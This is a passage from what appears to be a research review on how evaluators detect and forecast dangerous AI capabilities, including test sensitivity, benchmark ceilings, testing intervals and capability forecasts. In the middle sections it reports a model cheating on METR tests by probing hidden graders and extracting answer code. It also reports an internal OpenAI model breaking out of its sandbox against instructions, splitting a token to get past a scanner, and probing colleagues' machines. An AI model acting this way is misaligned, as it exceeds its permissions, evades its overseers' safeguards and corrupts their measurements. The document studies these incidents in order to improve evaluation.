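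Capability tests are harder to make realistic. An evaluator usually needs a known answer, a program that can check it and a closed environment where a dangerous action will do no harm. These features help a model recognise the test.

Another approach is to build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how much the conversation looked like a test, even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend starting with conversations from the same model family as the one being tested, which is easier for a developer than an outsider.

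These conversations are useful for studying how a model behaves with ordinary users, but less useful for finding the limit of its abilities. Few people ask for the hardest task a model could do, and users' requests rarely come with a verified answer. Li and colleagues also had to replay agents' sessions without access to the user's files and tools, so a model that would have succeeded by running code could only describe what it would do.

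Internal measurements require access to the model's weights and are still too unreliable to be used to determine whether a model recognised a particular task. For capability tests, it is more useful to fine-tune the model on correct solutions, which is also a precaution against sandbagging.

Evaluators could also measure the effect directly by running the same tasks under two conditions, *c*(1) with clear signs of a test and *c*(2) with as few as possible. Nayan and colleagues define such a gap for safety scores,

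*G* = |*S*(*c*(1)) − *S*(*c*(2))|,

and the same comparison would work for capability scores if the evaluator kept the sign, to see which condition scored lower. The changes must leave the tasks equally difficult, and the test must be large enough. With 500 tasks per condition and scores near 50%, two independent runs could differ by about six points through chance alone. Giving the model the same tasks in both conditions and comparing its results task by task would usually allow a smaller effect to show.

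## Gaps, ceilings and intervals in testing

Evaluators can miss a capability even when the model does not hide it and has good tools and a large token budget. Their tests may contain no task that requires it. The tasks may all be so easy that a very capable model scores about the same as a moderately capable one. Or nobody may have run the tests since the capability arose.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes the first two problems mathematically. It places all dangerous capabilities on a single scale of danger, *y*. At time *t*, the newest AI system has a true level *y*(*t*), which the evaluators do not know. Each test can show that the system reaches a certain level, and the evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level shown. No system can pass a test above its true level, so ŷ is a lower bound on *y*(*t*).

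The quality of the estimate depends on the test sensitivity *r*(*y*), the rate at which the tests detect danger near level *y*. One way to picture this is to imagine successful detections scattered along the scale, with an average of *r*(*y*) per level. The estimate is the highest of them below *y*(*t*). The chance that it lies no higher than ŷ is then the chance that there are no detections between ŷ and the true level:

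*F*(ŷ) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from ŷ to *y*(*t*).

The bias is the average estimate minus the true level. If the sensitivity is *k* everywhere, the estimate falls short by (1 − exp(−*k*·*y*(*t*)))/*k* on average, which soon settles near 1/*k*. That is about half a level for a sensitivity of 2 and about two levels for a sensitivity of 0.5.

### Missing a threshold

In the paper's main example, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 and rises by one level per time step, and the threshold for action is 5. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their reported results.

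Only a test above level 5 can reveal that a system has crossed the threshold. If sensitivity is constant, the chance that the crossing is still undetected *s* steps later is exp(−*ks*). After one step, this chance is 14% for the stronger tests and 61% for the weaker ones. After five steps, when the scale ends, it is still 8% for the weaker tests.

Bova and colleagues then reduce the sensitivity to 0.1 for levels above 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to write harder tests. In the last column of the table, every missed crossing counts as five undetected steps.

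| Sensitivity | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag when detected (steps) | Average undetected time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Under 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | About 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.27 | 2.8 |

The average lag is misleading when tests are missing. For the weaker tests, removing the harder tests lowers it from about 1.5 steps to 1.27, because many crossings that would have been detected late are never detected and drop out of the average. With those crossings included, the undetected time rises by a full step.

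Detection depends mostly on the tests just above the threshold. With a sensitivity of 2 between levels 5 and 6, these tests catch 86% of crossings within one step, even if there are almost no harder tests. If there were no tests between those levels, a crossing would go unnoticed for at least one step, however good the harder tests were. If the threshold were at level 8, where the sensitivity is only 0.1, the evaluators would miss 82% of crossings.

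Tests below the threshold cannot detect a crossing, but they can warn developers that one is near. Bova and colleagues show this by swapping the sensitivities, making the tests poor up to level 6 and good above it. The stronger version still detects nearly every crossing, about 1.4 steps late. But when the system reaches level 5, the average estimate is only about level 1, so a developer would have little reason to prepare safeguards.

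They therefore recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and harder ones. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises testing both at the threshold and within some margin of it.

### What the calculation assumes

A model can be excellent at one dangerous task and poor at another, so a single scale of danger cannot represent its abilities. On its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes AI capabilities as uneven and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. Good tests of hacking can therefore miss a model's biology capabilities entirely.

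The calculation also assumes that tests never give false positives. In practice a model may pass because it memorised the answers or cheated, which would make the estimate too high.

The most optimistic assumption is that tests fail independently. Many tests in a suite may share the same weak prompt or scaffold, and a model that sandbags may fail all of them. Suppose the whole suite is equally likely to have a sensitivity of 1 or 0, so that the average is 0.5. The chance of missing the crossing is then about 50% instead of 8%, and adding more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

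Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They found it hard to infer sensitivities from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. Their percentages are illustrations rather than estimates for an existing set of tests. The advice to have tests on both sides of a threshold depends much less on the exact numbers.

### Waiting for the next test

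The example treats testing as continuous, but developers test at intervals. If a capability is equally likely to arise at any time between two tests, and the next test will detect it, the wait averages half the interval and is at most the whole interval.

The consequences depend on how quickly models improve. If time horizons double every *D* months, an interval of τ months allows them to grow by a factor of

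2^(τ/*D*).

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. At that rate, a model that completes four-hour tasks in one test could have a successor that completes eleven-hour tasks in the next, six months later.

| Months between tests | Average wait (months) | Growth in time horizon between tests |
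|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 3 | 2.8 times |
| 12 | 6 | 8 times |

This wait adds to the delay caused by weak tests. If each round of testing has only a probability *q* of detecting the capability, independently of earlier rounds, the average wait becomes

τ(1/*q* − 1/2).

If tests are six months apart and each has a 50% chance of detecting a capability, detection takes an average of nine months after the capability arises. Testing twice as often reduces this to four and a half months. With tests that never miss, still six months apart, it would be three months. But repeating an unchanged test tends to produce the same result, so more frequent testing may shorten the delay less than calculated here.

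Running the test also takes time, usually at least one to two weeks. METR first adjusts its scaffold on a small set of tasks, then makes six attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. It could in theory finish these in a day, but its software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR also lacks the capacity to test every release. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measurement.

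Equal increases in the time horizon do not always reflect equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. For these systems, difficulty hardly increased as the time people need for a task rose from two minutes to 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a threshold lies between two and 30 minutes, a small improvement could carry a model past it well before the next scheduled test.

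The four-month doubling time may also be wrong for practical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own employees' tasks. After Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's measurements were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict.

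Part of the difference comes from who is timed on the tasks. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the work well may be up to ten times faster. As Naam points out, that doesn't fully explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. If horizons for some dangerous activity doubled only once a year, they would grow 1.4 times in the six months between tests, instead of 2.8 times. The average wait for the next test would still be three months.

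### Tests that are too easy

A test has a ceiling when its hardest tasks are too easy to measure the best models. METR's curve shows why precision disappears near the ceiling. With *b* = 1, a model with a 100-hour horizon succeeds on 86% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 200-hour horizon succeeds on 93%. If a suite contains ten such tasks and nothing longer, doubling the horizon adds less than one success on average, a difference that luck or a faulty task could easily produce.

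METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The uncertainty had grown before that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's horizon estimates with their 95% confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of about 4.9 hours at a 50% success rate, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. For Opus 4.6, released three months later, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At one doubling every four months, the ends of the second interval are 14 months of progress apart.

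The estimate for Opus 4.6 at an 80% success rate was less uncertain, at 70 minutes with an interval from 27 to 170 minutes. A ceiling therefore affects some thresholds more than others. METR could still use its suite to tell whether a model reliably completed one-hour tasks, but not whether it had passed a 40-hour threshold, however often METR ran the test.

Other suites have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score on *Think Fast*, a set of tasks that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the model's time horizon between eight minutes and one hour, a range of almost three doublings.

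On 20 November, METR published an updated evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. The update came just over six months after the warning on the tracker, long enough for the best models' horizons to triple at a four-month doubling time.

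Raising a test's ceiling is a lot of work because someone has to establish how long skilled people need for the new tasks. Timing one person on a single 200-hour task takes five working weeks. Evaluators can estimate the time instead, but then their measure of the task's difficulty becomes another source of error.

### Three results for one model

METR (2026) also tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests METR would use to judge its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

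The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos under this rule. But the rule can underestimate a model's time horizon, because a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success can overestimate it, because finding the answer in a hidden file does not show that the model could have written the program. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of its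 most informative long tasks.

If the horizon doubles every four months, going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes almost 11 months, and going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than 18. If a developer required added safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered the requirement under two of the three rules.

Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to agree on clear thresholds while designing a test, so that experts do not have to argue about them once the results are in. METR had its scoring rule in advance and still considered none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, a conclusion the horizon measurement could not have supported.

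### A gap that internal use revealed

Some capabilities and behaviours have no test until somebody encounters them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring when it began to do things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not shown.

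One incident involved a model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions, which said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to restrict what it could reach, blocked access to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the results.

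In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole string. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

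OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long periods, and built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

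The report does not list the tests the model took before employees started using it. OpenAI states only that its existing evaluations had not captured these failures, and that evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss them. It is therefore unclear whether the model was instructed to escape from a sandbox in any earlier test, or how long it would have had to try.

### An undetected ability or an undetected tendency

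That missing information matters because the incidents could reflect either of two testing failures. If OpenAI did not know that the model could find a weakness in the sandbox, testing missed an ability. If OpenAI knew that it could but did not expect it to do so without permission, testing missed a tendency.

An evaluator would test the ability by asking the model directly to break out of a sandbox and giving it several hours. They would test the tendency by assigning ordinary work, blocking one of the steps and seeing whether the model respected the block. A model could pass either test and fail the other. The GitHub incident shows that this model had both the ability and the tendency, but it doesn't show which of them OpenAI's tests had missed.

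OpenAI describes earlier models as less persistent, so it is unclear whether they lacked the skill to find the weakness or stopped looking too soon. A detection lag exists only if the model was able to escape before OpenAI knew it could. The published account gives no date for when that ability arose and no result from a direct test of it, so a lag can't be calculated. The account is better evidence of a gap in tests of behaviour.

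Short tests are especially likely to miss such behaviour. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs. If a model stops following a restriction only after ten hours, a hundred one-hour tests will not show the problem. A small test can also miss rare behaviour, just as it can miss rare successes. A company's employees may run thousands of sessions in a few weeks, which gives rare behaviour more chances to appear.

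METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on ability, which it considers the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, and METR does not think the usual pre-release tests can do it.

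### Models in use before their release

The incidents also show why waiting until just before public release to test a model is too late, since a company may use the model internally for months before offering it to customers. If employees start using a model in January and the company first tests it in May for a June release, the model has been in use for four months without a test, even though the test came a month before release.

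Internal use can expose a company to risks that customers' use does not, because the model may work directly on the company's own systems. Even after OpenAI had added its new safeguards, the model in one replay explored its user's machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines. The effects can also spread outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen them, and six successive record entries cited them.

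Public measurements miss unreleased models almost completely. METR's tracker covers public models, and METR publishes a result only once the model is public. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Someone relying on public tests that October would have underestimated how capable the best models were.

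This kind of access shortens the delay for the evaluator but not necessarily for everyone else. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say which depended on removed evidence, but outside researchers could not check the measurements.

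A developer could require a full set of tests before any employee uses a model. METR's process takes at least one to two weeks, so a company that produces new checkpoints every week would have to wait or test only some of them. OpenAI instead argues for limited, monitored use alongside the tests, on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. Its own case supports that argument, because use revealed a problem that the tests had missed. But the model had already acted outside its sandbox by the time OpenAI found the problem.

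### Why tests fall behind

Apollo Research argued in 2024 that the gap between the tests evaluators need and the tests they have would widen without much more investment. More capable models can do more things, so evaluators have more to test. Each test also becomes harder to build, because a list of questions cannot measure an agent that works for hours. A small team may need months of full-time work to produce one good set of tests, and running them is often only about a tenth of the total effort. Companies' safety policies had already begun to rely on tests that were unfinished or did not yet exist. Apollo thought the gap could be closed, because much of the work consists of fairly simple experiments that many people can do at once.

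Competition could make the shortage worse. Bova and colleagues simulated evaluators who invest heavily at first and then cut their spending as companies race to release models. The early tests keep the estimate of danger accurate for some time, which could persuade a government or company that it understands the risk. The error then grows suddenly when models pass the hardest of those tests, which in the simulation happens just beyond the danger threshold. Starting late is also expensive, because evaluators must build the same tests in less time and with less information about how quickly the danger is rising.

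METR's experience in 2026 fits part of this argument, since it extended its suite only after the best models had outgrown the old one. The November update also added open-ended tasks that require judgment, which are harder to score because no program can check the answer. In one of them, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems. If models could do this well, the progress that makes old tests obsolete would also help to replace them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

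## Forecasting when a capability will become detectable

If evaluators could forecast when a capability will show up in a test, they could build harder tests in time and developers could prepare safeguards. Researchers make four kinds of forecast, each from different data:

| Forecast | Starting data | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Within one training run | Measurements at earlier checkpoints | The training step at which the capability appears |
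| Across model sizes | Smaller or less trained models | The size or compute at which a larger model has it |
| Across calendar time | Scores of models that already exist | The date on which some model reaches a given score |
| From a small test to wide deployment | A few hundred or thousand requests to one model | The failures to expect among many more requests |

One kind of forecast can't replace another. Even if time horizons reliably double every four months, a developer can't tell from that trend at which step of the current run a model will learn to write exploits.

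### Fine-tuning weak models to predict stronger ones

Forecasting across model sizes is easier when small models already succeed occasionally. Hu and colleagues predicted a programming score almost exactly from success rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. When every existing model scores at chance on a task, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning such models on the task and measuring how much they improved.

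They used OpenLLaMA, a family of open language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. Models of different sizes performed about equally well when their pretraining loss was the same, both before and after fine-tuning. Checkpoints from a single training run could therefore stand in for a series of separate models. The researchers described the score on a task as a line that stays flat and then bends upwards:

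score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *B* is the score at chance, *A* is the slope after the bend and *E* is the loss at which the bend occurs. Loss falls as models improve, so a higher *E* means that the capability emerges earlier. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Fine-tune checkpoints that are still at chance, using different numbers of training examples, *D*.
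2. Observe where the bend occurs for each *D*. With more examples, weaker checkpoints rise above chance, so *E* increases.
3. Fit the curve *E*(*D*) = *k* · log(*D*)^α + *C*, where *k*, α and *C* are constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

Suppose the bend is at a loss of 2.3 with 1,000 examples and 2.2 with 100. If α is 1, each tenfold reduction in data lowers the bend by 0.1, so a model prompted with ten examples should start to succeed at a loss of 2.1.

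Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, the GSM8K school mathematics problems, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the curve using only checkpoints of the 3-billion-weight model, then compared its predictions with the larger models' results. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the actual bend. Loss is measured in nats, and a reduction of 0.1 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average.

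On GSM8K, results from the larger models showed that three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints had already passed the bend, even though they scored below 3%. The prediction was still accurate without those three checkpoints.

The researchers removed the most advanced checkpoints and repeated the fit to find out how early the method works. The table compares the compute of the first model to succeed with that of the best checkpoint needed to predict that success. The last column converts the gap into time, using Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year.

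| Benchmark | Reach in compute | Equivalent warning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5 months |

These times are too long if training methods also improve. The GSM8K figure is based on the earliest successful prediction, although a later one narrowly missed the 0.1-nat limit. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI has forecast scores across a thousandfold range of compute for tasks on which small models already have some success.

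They also tried a harder case, the APPS programming problems, of which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16%. Their curve predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no model of that size to check the prediction against.

The APPS forecast is also sensitive to small errors in loss. The predicted bend was 0.15 nats beyond the loss of the 70-billion-weight model, and reaching it would take more than four times as many weights. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats could mean almost a threefold error in model size.

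### Why the method works is unknown

Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the weak model already has or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have caused. They found that changing the model's weights was important, but that does not settle the question.

If fine-tuning brings out an existing ability, the curve predicts part of the detection lag, *t*(test) − *t*(known). If fine-tuning teaches the ability, the curve instead predicts when the capability will arise in models without that training.

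Without an explanation, it is also hard to know where the curve will stop working. All the models in the experiments were transformers that differed mainly in size and amount of training data. Models trained by distillation might have different abilities at the same loss. Fine-tuning may also help less on agents' tasks, which combine many skills. The method also needs training examples, often several hundred even for the smaller sets, and these could be hard to obtain for a dangerous task.

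### An early warning within one training run

A developer may also want to know when a capability will appear in a run that is already under way. Howe (2026) tried to predict this from a network's internal mechanisms in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, an independent, single-author preprint.

The capability was induction, a simple form of copying. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", a network capable of induction predicts "B". Two attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, usually do this together. A previous-token head records which token came before each token. An induction head uses that record to find what followed the earlier "A". The previous-token head is a precursor because the induction head depends on it.

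Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an invented language, changing only the random seed between runs. An alarm triggered when a measure of the previous-token head passed 0.10. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the alarm, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier alarms almost always learned induction earlier (rank correlation 0.977).

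An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning because it was detecting the change as it happened. Slight early improvements in copying barely predicted when the full skill would arrive.

From the first 15 runs, Howe calculated a forecast interval 300 steps wide, which contained the actual arrival in all of the other 15. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before training new networks. The rule was correct in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 with a different invented language.

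The fixed number of steps stopped working when the pace of training changed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, made the warning 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule was more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to induction, so

*t*(capability) ≈ 1.19 × *t*(alarm).

Howe tested this rule at another learning rate, predicting that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. All five runs fell within that range. If the same rule applied to a 90-day training run and the alarm went off on day 50, the developer would expect the capability to appear around day 60, with a range of day 55 to day 68. But nobody has shown that the ratio holds for large models or for other capabilities.

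Saved checkpoints of public models show the same order. In Pythia and two generations of OLMo, another open model family, the previous-token head formed before induction. One OLMo checkpoint already had the head but showed no sign of induction. These checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing precisely, and each set of training settings usually has only one run.

### Runs in which the capability cannot form

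An alarm that goes off in every run will look perfect if every run eventually learns the skill. To measure false alarms, researchers need runs in which the skill never appears. Stopping an ordinary run early is not enough, because the skill might have appeared later, as the alarm predicted.

Howe therefore trained 15 networks that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on a language without repetition, so copying never helped them. The other five had only one layer, which cannot support the two-part mechanism. The alarm did not go off for any of the 15.

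That test was easy because a previous-token head was also of little use in the language without repetition. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token helped to predict the next one, even without copying. The alarm went off in all 10 runs in which induction could not form, because the head now had another use and its appearance no longer meant that induction was coming.

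A combined alarm, which required both the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying at the same checkpoint, worked better. It gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs and a median of 1,900 steps of warning in the 10 runs that learned induction. However, zero false alarms in 10 runs is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 26%.

A company training a leading model has only one run, with no matching run in which the capability is blocked. Howe suggests creating such controls by removing the training data that a capability requires, which is possible in principle at any scale. Doing this for a large model would be expensive, and the company would need to know which data to remove. It would also need to know the capability's precursor, which researchers have not identified for most dangerous capabilities.

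In Howe's experiments on grokking, one internal measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but raised false alarms in a new test. It had mostly been detecting a change that the researcher had made to the training procedure. Another forecaster produced few false alarms in ordinary runs but stopped giving advance warning when the procedure changed. Developers change their training methods between models, so an alarm calibrated on one model could fail on the next.

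### From a small test to wide deployment

Even for a finished model, a test with 1,000 requests can miss behaviour that appears among the millions of requests users send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such behaviour by measuring how close each request in a small test came to causing it.

For each request, they estimated the elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour. An evaluator can sample many responses to the same request, or calculate the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities. The researchers then converted *p* into a score,

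ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests:

ψ(*n*) = *c* + *d* · log(*n*).

Here ψ(*n*) is the score that one request in *n* reaches, and *c* and *d* are constants. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger *n*.

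Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure (10^−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third. If ψ follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in requests, to about −2.7 at 10,000 requests and −1.8 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then cause a failure about once in 60 attempts. A test of 1,000 requests with one response to each would almost certainly have produced no failures.

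Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some errors were much larger, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50.

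Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. Fitting a line to the highest scores gave forecasts that were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, but a model could give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full responses and searched them for keywords. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

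The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the evaluator did. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users send different kinds. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal could find a weakness much sooner than forecast. The study's largest simulated deployments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test, far below the billions of requests that popular models receive. A developer could reduce both problems by continuing to update the forecast after release with data from actual use.

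### The record of trend forecasts

Forecasts across calendar time usually extend a trend in past scores. If a model's time horizon is *H* and doubles every *D* months, the best models should reach a horizon *H*\* after

*D* · log₂(*H*\*/*H*) months.

METR uses this exponential form because it fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A curve that eventually levels off would be more realistic if progress is going to slow, but it is almost impossible to fit before the slowdown begins, because small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

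A survey in spring 2026 provides an early test of people's forecasts. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public how far METR's 80% time horizon would rise. When the survey opened on 20 April, the highest measured value was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for an 8-hour horizon |
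|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This result exceeded the public's forecast and came within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' median forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

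The same result makes the longer forecasts look conservative. Starting from 3.1 hours in May, the horizon would reach eight hours in October 2026 if it doubled every four months, and in February 2027 if it doubled every seven. But one model's result can lie well above the trend, and METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June did not produce a figure robust enough to confirm the pace.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes rapid improvement in capabilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. For instance, when METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. A forecast that is correct for tasks a program can check may therefore be wrong for other tasks.

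Forecasters have also overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews predictions for 2025. Scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose faster than the combined forecast, but some participants expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks.

Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

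### Trends that change speed

A trend forecast can also fail because the pace of progress changes. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand as quickly.

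Progress inside at least one company seems to have accelerated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's November report on Anthropic, which used the company's own index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that speed, progress that would have taken a year takes just over six months. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it considered that share very uncertain.

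The index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Naam found slow growth on OpenAI employees' own tasks, so it is also uncertain how much the acceleration affects practical work.

Still, the result surprised some forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, and adding unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Forecasters who see only public models may therefore be late to notice a change of pace.

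The choice of test can also change the trend. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The models were the same, but the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Extending a trend to tasks longer than any in the suite adds more uncertainty, because equal multiples of human time do not always represent equal increases in difficulty for AI, as Fithian found.

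### When precursors give no warning

Companies' safety policies often rely on tests for precursors, which are easier skills that should appear before a dangerous one. Once a model has a precursor, the company plans to use the time before the dangerous skill appears to add safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that this plan can fail even if the tests work correctly.

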